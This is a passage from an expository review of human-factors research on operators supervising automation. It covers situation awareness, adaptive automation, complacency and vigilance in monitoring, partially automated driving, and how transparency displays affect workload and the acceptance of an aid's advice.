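Endsley's explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, because awareness also fell in the navigation experiment, where people had no second task. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the number of tasks mattered, although only four of their 18 experiments used a single task. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same crews two degrees of automation, each with and without other work, and pausing the simulation to ask about the current state of the plant. If Endsley is right, adding other work should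 lower awareness more at the higher degree of automation.

### Handing tasks back

If people lose awareness because they have stopped doing a task, one remedy is to let them do it some of the time. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the computer during the work. The computer might return a task at set intervals, after a particular event, or when the operator's performance or physiological state reaches a threshold. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to switch.

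A period of manual control makes people process the situation actively again, gives them direct feedback and lets them practise. The automation can still take over at busy times. Kaber studied this approach in his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, by passing control between the person and the computer for varying lengths of time. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined these switches with different levels of automation. According to Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, the level of automation had the most effect on how much work people got through on the main task, while periods of adaptive control improved their performance on a second monitoring task.

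Johnson also combined 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with a fixed arrangement. Task performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, safety and failure management by about 0.30, and workload by about 0.50. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, an improvement of 0.30 would put the average person with adaptive or adaptable automation ahead of about 62% of people without it.

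The evidence behind them is hard to assess. The fixed arrangement was manual control in some studies and static automation in others. Manual control should produce high workload and good awareness, and static automation may do the reverse, so a designer can't tell from an average over both what adaptive automation would add to either. The safety category combines awareness scores with measures of detecting critical events and recovering from failures. Johnson also gives only rounded results, and the margin of error is exactly ±0.25 for all three outcomes. That would be a surprising coincidence, since different studies measured different outcomes.

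In an experiment on adaptable automation, people who could choose the degree of automation did better than those working manually while the automation worked, but worse when it failed. People using intermediate automation handled faults about as well as those working manually, but did not get the full benefit of adaptable automation in normal conditions. Operators who can choose may well pick the level of automation that makes routine work easiest, which is also the one most likely to leave them unprepared for a failure.

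The timing of a switch also matters. The students with the uncrewed vehicle did worse on their map task when the automation switched on and off than when it stayed on. Someone who takes a task back has to find out its current state while still doing their other work, which may briefly take more effort than the task itself. Johnson found that switches triggered by the operator's state helped most and switches triggered by poor performance helped least. Earlier experiments had found that performance triggers could increase fatigue and anxiety. A system that steps in after a mistake may feel like a reprimand, and one that hands back a task as soon as performance improves may do so just when the operator has brought another task under control.

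Operators also need to know when responsibility for a task has switched. If an adaptive system hands back a task as quietly as altitude hold disengaged on Flight 401, the operator might not realize they have it.

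## Why operators miss automation failures while monitoring

Operators supervising automation may miss its failures even when they have no more important duty than noticing them. Researchers often attribute this to automation complacency, which means checking automation too little to catch its failures, usually while attending to something else.

There are three main explanations for why operators miss automation failures. Other tasks may distract them, they may have good reason to check a reliable system only rarely, or they may be unable to monitor effectively for long, even with nothing else to do. Passive processing may add to the problem in any of these cases, because it can leave people aware of the facts but not of what they mean. The explanation matters to designers because the remedies conflict. Removing other tasks should help if those tasks are distracting operators, but could make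 things worse if operators are bored.

### Attention that goes to other tasks

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The full simulation had three tasks: manual tracking and fuel management, which people did themselves, and monitoring for system malfunctions, which was automated. The automation missed some malfunctions, which people were supposed to catch.

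The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some people at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability detected an average of 33% of the automation's failures, compared with 82% for people with alternating reliability. The two constant levels average out to the same reliability as alternating between them, so the number of failures does not explain the gap.

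When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability changed. We would expect this if other tasks cause the misses. But the tracking and fuel management tasks were removed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the misses. Multiple resource theory suggests it was mainly fuel management, which requires looking and planning. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, arithmetic disrupted people who were watching an autopilot, but an extra steering task did not.

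A shortage of mental resources can't fully explain the missed failures, because everyone had the same tracking and fuel tasks. If those tasks had left too little capacity for monitoring, the operators whose automation varied in reliability should have missed as many failures as those whose automation had constant reliability. The variable-reliability group evidently had enough capacity to do all three tasks fairly well, and the constant-reliability group presumably did too, but used it on something else.

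Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, centre their account of complacency on this shift of attention. They argue that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one and the operator comes to favour the manual tasks. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, so operators learn that it is safe and skip more checks. Noticing a failure leads them to skip fewer. Operators form a stable impression of how far they can leave the automation alone when its reliability is constant, and changing reliability disturbs that impression.

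Evidence on practice supports this account. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts show complacency as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it, even though practice should make manual tasks easier and so leave more capacity for monitoring. They also concluded that complacency overlaps with automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an aid did not point it out, or follow the aid when it is wrong. The Detroit crew made the first kind of error when they relied on a warning that stayed silent instead of checking their flaps. Having a second person in the cockpit did not prevent the error, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

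The 1993 experiment has an important limit. Even at the higher reliability, the automation missed one malfunction in eight, so people were regularly reminded that it was imperfect. Most automation in service fails far less often, so someone who catches nearly every failure in a half-hour session might still miss the only one in six months of night shifts.

### When rare checks are the sensible choice

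Calling an operator complacent implies that the operator should have checked more often. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers had not shown this. They reasoned that any way of dividing attention leaves gaps, so even an operator who follows the best possible monitoring schedule will miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a well-informed operator would check, and then show that the operator being studied checked less often.

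A small example shows how checking rarely can be the right decision. Suppose a fault appears on a display for ten minutes before it does any harm, so that one check every ten minutes would catch every fault. Each check costs 1 point, which is the value of the other work the operator gives up to make it. Each missed fault costs 200 points. All these values are invented. Over 100 hours, the totals are as follows:

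| Average time between faults | Cost of missing every fault | Cost of checking every ten minutes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 200 | 600 | Not checking |
| 20 hours | 1,000 | 600 | Checking |
| 5 hours | 4,000 | 600 | Checking |

With the most reliable system, never checking is the better choice, even though the operator will miss every fault. The value of checking depends on the stakes as well as the reliability. If the penalty for a miss were 2,000 points instead of 200, regular checks would be worthwhile even with that system.

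In many jobs the harm grows for as long as a fault continues, and then the best policy is to check at intervals rather than never. If checks are evenly spaced, the interval with the lowest total cost is

best interval = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (faults per hour × cost per hour of delay))

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and 200 points for each hour a fault goes unnoticed, and a fault occurs once every 100 hours. The operator should then check once an hour, and the average fault would go unnoticed for half an hour. If faults were four times as common, the best interval would be half an hour. So an operator should check a more reliable system less often, but the checking rate should fall by a smaller factor than the fault rate.

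*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention and identifies the one with the lowest penalty. Surprisingly, the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. The table above shows one way this can happen, since checking every ten minutes is better whether faults come every 20 hours or every 5.

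The model was then compared with earlier data from people using the simulation. Those with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, by the model's measure, than people in the other conditions. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency that grows with trust should have made it less efficient. They may therefore have been learning an unfamiliar job rather than becoming complacent. This conclusion depends on the penalties set in the model. If the participants thought a missed failure mattered less than the model assumed, they could have been dividing their attention sensibly all along.

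Researchers can avoid some of that difficulty by telling people the penalty for a miss. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) did this in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, with 30 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself and held its speed but could not drive around a stopped vehicle. Drivers earned a point each time they found a Q among Os on a touchscreen. They lost 15 points if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 if they hit it or the car had to brake at the last moment. The highest scorers won money.

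Two or three stopped vehicles blocked the car's lane in each ten-minute session, so a driver who ignored the road could lose up to 75 points. If each look at the road took a third as long as a search, a driver would lose the same 75 points by looking 225 times, or once every 2.7 seconds. A driver who looked up every five or ten seconds and avoided all three vehicles would therefore score well above one who ignored the road and hit them.

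Spoken messages change how much a driver gains by looking up at the road. In one session the car gave no messages, in another it announced the obstacle, and in a third it also suggested what to do. Petersen and colleagues found that the messages increased drivers' trust and improved their performance on the search task. They treated looking at the road less as a sign of trust, and better search performance as a benefit. A researcher looking for complacency could describe the same behaviour as too little monitoring. If the messages always come in time, the driver is right to rely on them, because looking up adds little. If they sometimes fail, whether the driver should rely on them depends on how often they fail, which a driver cannot easily find out.

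The main practical weakness of the case for rare checks is that operators seldom know the failure rate and have to judge it from experience, which can easily mislead them. In the ten-minute example, checking becomes worthwhile if faults come more often than about once every 33 hours. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no faults in 100 hours. An operator who saw none and stopped checking would be acting on reasonable but misleading evidence, and would then get less evidence to correct the mistake.

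An assessment of how an operator divides attention also needs to include the harm to everyone affected. In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the other car died. A way of dividing attention that suits the operator may be unacceptable to the people the automation could hurt.

### Vigilance and underload

Misses can also occur when nothing else needs the operator's attention. During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches missed signals they should have been able to see. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

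Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching for signals uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The usual explanation for missed signals had long been that the work was too dull to keep people alert. Warm and his colleagues reviewed experiments in which people on watch rated their workload as high and felt more stressed afterwards. In some experiments, blood flow to the brain slowed over the watch as people detected fewer signals. It did not slow in people who looked at the same display without having to detect anything.

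On this account, operators can miss failures even without a competing task because monitoring is itself exhausting. The operator has to keep comparing the display with a memory of what is normal, and can't safely rest because the signal might come at any moment. A driver steering by hand gets constant feedback from the road, but someone watching for a failure may make this comparison thousands of times and find nothing.

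How far this applies to automation depends on how long signs of the failure stay visible. Many laboratory tasks use faint signals that vanish in a fraction of a second, so people miss them if their attention lapses even briefly. A wrong reading on a control panel may stay there for several minutes, in which case a lapse only delays its discovery. This may partly explain why people in the 1993 experiment did so well when monitoring was their only task.

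In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton point out that many jobs overload people only in exceptional circumstances, so automation mostly relieves them of work they could manage. They think this can leave people underloaded, and propose that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. They call this Malleable Attentional Resources Theory.

Suppose automation cuts demand to three units for the earlier operator, who can supply ten units of effort and normally uses eight. If capacity stays at ten, the operator has seven units to spare and can handle a failure that needs six in total. If capacity has shrunk to five, the same failure overloads the operator. Residual capacity calculated from the operator's usual limit would then overstate the resources available when the failure occurred.

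Young and Stanton connect this with research on arousal, a person's general state of physiological activation. People often perform best at a moderate level of arousal. They discuss the suggestion that arousal increases attentional resources but reduces working memory capacity, which would make both extremes harmful. Kahneman had already thought that attentional capacity varied with arousal. Young and Stanton add that a fall in the demands of the task can itself lower this capacity.

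In a later driving simulator study, the researchers estimated drivers' capacity by dividing their correct answers on a visual side task by the seconds they spent looking at it. This figure fell when automation took over more of the driving, which the researchers interpreted as reduced capacity. But drivers with little else to do have no reason to hurry, so they may have spent longer on each answer. Offering a reward for speed would help separate the two explanations, because drivers could speed up if they had only been taking their time, but not if their capacity had shrunk.

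Warm and his colleagues thought monitoring demanded too much, while Young and Stanton worry about jobs that demand too little. Both could be right, because "monitoring" covers different jobs. An operator who has to search a display continuously for faint signs of trouble is working hard, even if he hardly moves, while one who expects an alarm to sound at any trouble may be doing almost nothing.

### Adding and removing other work

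The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an operator's other duties change.

| Explanation | Adding other work | Removing other work |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for attention | More misses, especially if the work requires looking or planning | Fewer misses |
| Rational allocation | Fewer checks, because each one takes time from something valuable | More checks, because each one costs less |
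| Exhausting vigilance | A faster decline if the work uses the same resources | Detection still declines over a long watch |
| Underload | A moderate amount may reduce misses | Misses may increase |

Competition and rational allocation both predict more misses when the operator gets busier, so they are hard to tell apart by varying the workload. A better test would keep the workload constant and raise the penalty for missing a failure. An operator who had chosen to check rarely should then check more often and do a little less of the other work, while one who was already overloaded might have no good way to respond.

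The two explanations based on long watches lead to different predictions about light extra work. Answering a few questions over the radio during a quiet night would add to the strain if vigilance is exhausting, but might help if the operator is underloaded. An experiment to test this would have to compare several amounts of extra work, since even Young and Stanton would expect too much to cause overload.

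Participants detected failures well in the 1993 single-task condition, which favours the explanations that attribute misses to other tasks, at least for short sessions with frequent failures. The result is weak evidence about a whole shift in which one failure might occur.

### Drivers in partially automated cars

Partially automated cars steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In principle, this should leave drivers with spare capacity for spotting hazards. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing partially automated with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total, and 19 of the studies took place on real roads.

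The table gives the main differences in standardised units, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive figure means the outcome was higher with automation.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from areas relevant to driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
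| Other activities, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers looked away considerably more with automation, but their workload hardly changed. The glance result is the most reliable because Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in it. The evidence on other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker because they found signs of publication bias and the overall effect comes largely from three groups of simulator drivers. In some of the road studies, researchers were watching the drivers or had restricted phone use, so the small effect on real roads may understate what drivers do alone.

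Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising the car bores drivers, who then look for something else to do, which brings their workload back to a comfortable level. This would explain why their behaviour changed so much while their workload stayed the same. It would also mean that the unchanged workload does not rule out underload, since drivers might have been underloaded without these other activities.

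One of their own comparisons fits this suggestion poorly. If drivers use other activities to make up for the easier driving, automation should lower workload most clearly when they have no other task. But in the twelve studies without an extra task, self-rated workload was almost the same with and without automation. In the five studies that gave drivers an extra task in both modes, self-rated workload was clearly lower with automation, by 0.58 standard units. This pattern fits competition between tasks better, because an extra task is easier to manage when the driver doesn't also have to steer. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because drivers without a set task could still look at the scenery or daydream, and the studies differed in other ways.

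It is also unclear whether drivers' vigilance declines more over time with automation. Several studies used a test in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. In three of them, responses slowed more over the drive with automation than without it, as we would expect if vigilance was failing. Other studies found the opposite trend. Slow responses are ambiguous too, because the driver could be either busy or half asleep.

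Together, the results best fit Parasuraman and Manzey's version of competition, in which people shift their attention to other things without being overloaded. In two studies, only drivers who had experience with partial automation engaged more in other activities when it was on, which suggests they had learned to monitor the car less. Rational allocation could explain that equally well. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how often the drivers had to intervene and how serious they thought a mistake would be.

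The meta-analysis also did not measure whether drivers missed automation failures. Some of the extra looking around may have been useful. In one simulator study, drivers with automation spent more time looking at cues that helped them anticipate what other traffic would do. Glance length is also an uncertain measure of danger. US guidelines for manual driving treat single glances of more than two seconds as a sign of a distracting task. Just before the San Antonio crash, the driver's glances at the console were all shorter than two seconds, but he barely looked at the road between them.

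A camera that warns drivers to look ahead should counter this shift in gaze. It would help much less with a failure of vigilance, because a tired or underloaded driver may be looking straight at a stopped car and still react too late.

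## How automation transparency can lower or raise an operator's load

If operators miss failures partly because checking takes effort they would rather spend on other work, designers can try to make checking easier by making the automation more transparent. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this kind of transparency "seeing into" the system in their review of experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They distinguish it from "seeing through", where equipment such as a remote-controlled robot responds so well that its operator hardly notices it.

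They also give reasons to expect that transparency could either lower or raise workload. An operator who gets information about a system directly has less to work out but more to take in. Which effect is larger should depend on what the operator was doing before the information appeared.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a widely used model of what to show operators, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. The model applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to agents, meaning software or robots that pursue goals with some independence. It adapts the levels, which describe what a person knows, to describe what a display should provide.

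| Level | What the person knows (Endsley) | What the display shows (Chen and colleagues) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is there | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Send Hawk and Panther to search for a man |
| 2 | What it means | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians |
| 3 | What will happen next | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty | Hawk should arrive first, but the search could take any length of time |

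The examples are based on messages about uncrewed vehicles in Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency always to increase trust, because a good display should make the operator trust an unreliable agent less. The aim is to reduce both misuse and disuse, so that operators accept the agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Even then, an operator who correctly rejects a bad plan may replace it with another bad one.

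In Endsley's theory, higher levels of awareness build on lower ones. Chen and colleagues treat their levels of transparency as separate kinds of information, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. But experiments usually add the levels in order, so the display with predictions also has the most to read. If operators do best or worst with that display, we can't tell whether the kind of information or the amount made the difference. Testing a display that shows the action (level 1) and outcome (level 3) without the reasons (level 2) would help separate the two effects.

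### Why information does not guarantee awareness

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) matches the three levels of display to perception, comprehension and projection. This is a reasonable guide to what each kind of information is for, but people don't necessarily gain awareness at the level the designer intended. An operator may remember that a plan has an 80% chance of success without knowing what that number depends on. She has perceived the agent's projection but can't revise it when conditions change. An expert, however, may see only the proposed route and work out the reasons and likely outcome himself.

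In one experiment that the 2018 article describes, people understood a robot's reasoning better when its display showed both reasons and predictions than when it left out the predictions. Adding level 3 information therefore helped with more than projection, possibly because seeing the expected consequences helped people understand why the robot acted as it did.

An operator can also understand the agent and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a planning aid avoids a road because of fog that has since lifted. The operator knows why the aid chose its route but wrongly believes the road is still foggy. Endsley's concept of situation awareness includes the road as well as the aid, so a test that covers only the aid's reasoning would overestimate this operator's awareness.

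How researchers define transparency can hide this problem. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of the interface, while Bhaskara describes it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour and intentions. On Bhaskara's definition, better transparency would mean better awareness of the agent regardless of experimental results. Researchers can test whether transparency improves awareness only if they define the two separately.

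### When an explanation saves work

Suppose a planning aid sends a vehicle that is farther from the target than another. An operator who sees only the choice has to look up both vehicles and compare their speed and equipment to find out why. Chen and colleagues describe a display by Kilgore and Voshell that spares the operator much of this work. Vehicles that will arrive sooner have larger icons, and the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can quickly see that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment.

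Kilgore and Voshell also proposed showing fuel as a set of blocks, with a red line at the level where a vehicle should refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, the display highlights the blocks that the plan would use. This reduces the load on working memory, because the operator doesn't have to project the remaining fuel by subtracting one quantity from another while remembering the refuelling limit. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes a simpler case, in which a robot tells people what has caused an abnormal condition on the road so they don't have to guess.

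Reasons can also reveal mistakes that the operator could not otherwise have found. If an aid reports that it is avoiding a bridge because of a weight limit, an operator who knows that the limit no longer applies can correct the plan. Without the reason, the operator might have assumed that the aid had information about the bridge that they lacked.

An explanation lowers the operator's load only if it replaces work she would otherwise have done. If she reads it and still goes through the raw data as before, it adds work. If she accepts it without checking, her load falls, but she may accept bad advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that greater transparency led people to verify advice less without making their decisions more accurate. A lower workload rating therefore doesn't show whether checking has become easier or people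 are doing less of it. To find out, researchers also need to record what people look at and how often they accept wrong advice.

### When an explanation adds work

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as operators received more information, because they would have more to read. They thought calculating projections for the operator would offset part of this increase. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) warn that too much detail can also distract people from what is critical.

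Extra detail can also give the operator a new inference to make instead of replacing one. In experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helped people guide a convoy, one version gave dense fog as the reason for changing the route. Another version added that the report of fog was an hour old. The report's age matters, but the operator then has to judge whether the fog is still there.

Accurate information can also save less time than it takes to read. Akash and colleagues had people search buildings as quickly as possible with advice from a robot. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but anyone who met gunmen while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. Suppose that one in ten buildings the robot reports as safe contains gunmen (an invented figure). Searching all of these buildings in light armour would take an average of 5 seconds each. Someone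 who always knew the truth would choose the right armour and average 3.4 seconds. Further information can therefore save at most 1.6 seconds per building, so a display that takes longer than that to read would slow the search even if it were perfectly accurate. More reading would be worthwhile if a mistake could cause a real injury.

An explanation can also raise load by prompting checks that the operator was not making. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an aid proposes ten plans an hour, and checking a plan takes 40 seconds with raw data or 15 seconds with an explanation. An operator who already checked every plan would save 250 seconds an hour. One who had checked only two would spend 150 seconds instead of 80 if the explanations led him to check all ten. Each check would be easier, but he would have less time for other work.

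Under the earlier rule for spacing checks, an explanation that cuts the time each check takes to a quarter halves the best interval between checks. An operator who was already checking at the best interval would then check twice as often but spend half as much time checking in total. If an operator's total checking time rises after such an explanation is added, either he was checking too rarely before or he is now checking more often than necessary.

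### Working out the interference

Wickens's simple formula adds the demands of two tasks to their overlap. It can be used to show how these changes might affect an operator who answers written messages while checking a planning aid. The scores below are illustrative, not measured.

| How the operator checks the aid | Demand of messages | Demand of checking | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
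| Reads raw data as text | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reads a written explanation instead | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Looks at a diagram instead | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Listens to a spoken explanation instead | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Messages and raw text match on all four dimensions because both require the operator to perceive and think, use words, and look closely at a screen. A written explanation that replaces the operator's own inference lowers the demand of checking by one point. A diagram lowers the overlap by another point because it is mainly spatial. A spoken explanation is still verbal, but it lowers the overlap by two points compared with text because it leaves the operator's eyes free for the messages.

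If a written explanation persuades an operator to start checking the aid, the interference from checking rises from 0 to 7. She should learn more about the aid's plan, but her replies to messages may become slower or less accurate. We can't judge from the formula whether the change is worthwhile, because that depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much the messages matter.

The score also leaves out how long the tasks overlap. An operator who reads both the raw data and the explanation still scores 8, the maximum, although this takes longer than reading the raw data alone.

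The score is also limited to pairs of tasks. Suppose the operator also listens to radio calls with a demand of 2. The interference score with the calls is 5 for a written explanation and 6 for a spoken one, because the operator must listen to both the speech and the calls. Changing from text to speech therefore lowers interference with the messages by two points and raises interference with the radio by one. The formula has no rule for combining these changes, so a designer would have to test all three tasks together.

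### Predictions that experiments could test

Because transparency can spare operators some inference but also give them more to read, researchers can explain almost any change in workload after the fact. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may help in some conditions and hurt in others, it may make little difference, or the studies may have been too small to tell.

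Researchers can improve their studies by first measuring how people check the automation's advice without an explanation, then predicting what an explanation will change. They also need to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Otherwise, the explanation may seem to save people effort when they are just following the recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* separates the two by testing additional information and recommendations independently.

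| Condition | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Extra reading harms other tasks mainly when little capacity is left | It harms them just as much when plenty is left |
| Time pressure | A long explanation helps less when people have less time | It helps just as much under a short deadline |
| Format | Speech interferes less than text with written messages, but more with radio calls | The same format interferes less with both |
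| Expertise | In routine cases, an explanation that draws the conclusion saves novices more work than experts | Experts save as much work as novices |
| Attention control | People with weaker control gain more from an explanation that replaces inference, and less from one that adds reading | The differences are absent or go the other way |
| Reliability | When operators have other work, explanations help them catch fewer of an aid's errors if the aid is usually right | They help equally at high and low reliability |

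To test the prediction about spare capacity, researchers need to measure performance on every task. An operator may use an explanation well by delaying replies to messages, so accurate decisions about the aid don't show that the explanation left other tasks unaffected. An experiment can't detect this effect if participants only judge the advice.

Whether a deadline puts people under time pressure depends on how much time they need. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compares deadlines of 25 and 12 seconds. If people can read an explanation in five seconds, the shorter deadline may hardly affect how they use it. A very brief explanation could even become more useful under pressure if it replaces a calculation that people no longer have time to do.

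The format prediction is stronger because it requires people to answer messages better with spoken explanations, but to do better with written ones when the other task is listening to the radio. Speech being easier to understand could explain the first result but not the second. Researchers should keep the wording the same and measure both tasks over several minutes, since the start of speech can draw attention away from a message.

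The effect of expertise is harder to predict because experts need less explanation but can understand more of it. A sentence explaining a familiar situation may save a novice from having to reason it out, but an expert who recognises the situation may not need it. A technical explanation could instead help the expert more, because the novice may not know what the constraints mean. The prediction that novices benefit more therefore applies to explanations that state the conclusion in terms both groups understand. The difference in benefit should also shrink when the situation is new to the experts.

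Measuring people's attention control, their ability to keep attention on what matters and resist distraction, could help show whether an explanation mainly saves work or adds it. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that only people with better attention control were more accurate with transparency. This suggests that the explanations took effort to use, although the people who didn't benefit may not have read them. Tracking where they looked would help distinguish these possibilities.

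The more reliable an aid is, the less often an operator will find an error by reading its explanations. If the aid is right 75% of the time and each explanation takes ten seconds to read, the operator reads for an average of 40 seconds per error. If the aid is right 99% of the time, that rises to 1,000 seconds. An operator with other work therefore has good reason to stop reading the more reliable aid's explanations, even if they would reveal every error.

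A designer could reduce this load by having the aid indicate when it is less confident. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) proposes that low confidence could prompt people to examine an explanation when an error is more likely. This would help only if the aid made more errors when its confidence was low. Otherwise, operators would spend time checking good advice and overlook errors the aid made with high confidence.

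If these predictions are right, a fixed amount of explanation will suit some moments of a shift better than others. Akash and colleagues varied transparency according to estimates of the operator's trust and workload. They inferred workload from response time, but an operator can also respond slowly because they are reading carefully. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues instead let operators choose how much to see (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 2025). This avoids estimating workload, but operators must then decide whether an explanation is worth reading before they know what it contains.

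## Transparency experiments in which the operator only checks advice

In many recent experiments on transparency, the participant's only job is to decide whether to accept an automated aid's advice. These experiments can show whether an explanation makes the advice easier to check, but not whether it takes attention away from other work. A group at the University of Western Australia has produced much of this evidence with one task, in which an aid recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission.

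### The uncrewed vehicle task

The participant sees a map with a search area and two vehicles. Each vehicle has three scores, for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will use. Lower scores are better, and percentages show how much each score counts on that mission. Four symbols mark conditions such as rain or traffic, each with the amount it adds to or subtracts from a score. A condition affects a vehicle only if it lies on that vehicle's path. The aid recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts it or picks the other vehicle, Plan B, and then learns which was right.

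Suppose arrival time counts for 80% in choosing a vehicle for a mission (all figures in this example are invented). Vehicle 1 would normally arrive in 20 minutes and vehicle 2 in 26, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. An aid that did not account for the storm would recommend vehicle 1.

With low transparency, the participant sees only how much importance the aid gave each score, and has to find the storm and do the sum to discover the mistake. With high transparency, bar graphs also show the aid's score for each vehicle, the conditions it counted and the amounts it added or subtracted. Vehicle 1's bar would show 20 minutes with no storm symbol above it, and a green border would mark it as the faster vehicle. The graphs spare the participant most of the arithmetic, but the participant still has to look back at the map to notice that the storm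 was left out. The explanation makes the wrong recommendation look well supported to anyone who doesn't compare it with the map.

### Accuracy, time and workload

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft gave this task to 131 students. Each student did 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency, and had up to 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right 75% of the time, and the students knew that it was "only reasonably reliable". In a tenth of the missions where its advice was right, its calculations contained a harmless error, so rejecting every plan with a mistake in it would sometimes have been wrong.

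| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to make a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All the differences except the one in rejecting wrong advice were statistically significant, though the drop in workload was small. Over 100 missions, high transparency produced about four more correct decisions, nearly all of them from accepting correct advice.

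The students had also practised on 20 missions without the aid, and got about 83% of them right in about 14 seconds each. They got about the same percentage right with the aid at low transparency, so the aid alone seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate. Accuracy rose only when they could see the aid's calculations. The comparison with practice is rough, because the students were still learning the task then.

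With high transparency, students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Checking the advice less would have made them worse at this, so it cannot by itself explain why they decided faster and agreed more often. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice from a general readiness to agree. Both increased, and their effects on wrong advice cancelled out, so students rejected about the same share of it. On the theory's usual assumptions, if only the ability had improved, that share would have risen to about 77%.

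Being readier to agree may have been reasonable, because three in four recommendations were correct. To make the most correct decisions, a student who could tell good advice from bad this well should have accepted about 94% of correct advice and rejected only about 66% of wrong advice. By Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency, the students were if anything slightly too suspicious. That calculation treats both kinds of error as equally serious. If accepting a bad plan could destroy a vehicle and rejecting a good one would only waste fuel, operators should reject more advice, and this display did little to help them do so.

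### Confidence information

For 67 of the students, the aid also showed a confidence level with each recommendation. Recommendations marked "somewhat" confident were right 60% of the time and those marked "highly" confident 90% of the time, as the students had learned in training.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
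| Time to make a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Students given the information clearly used it, since they agreed less often with less confident advice and spent longer on it. But they did not become reliably better at telling whether the advice was right, and they did no better overall than students without the information. The 64% figure is imprecise because each block of 100 missions included only five wrong recommendations made with high confidence.

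The aid made more errors when its confidence was low, but transparency helped no more in those cases than when confidence was high. This is disappointing for the idea that low confidence could prompt people to examine an explanation.

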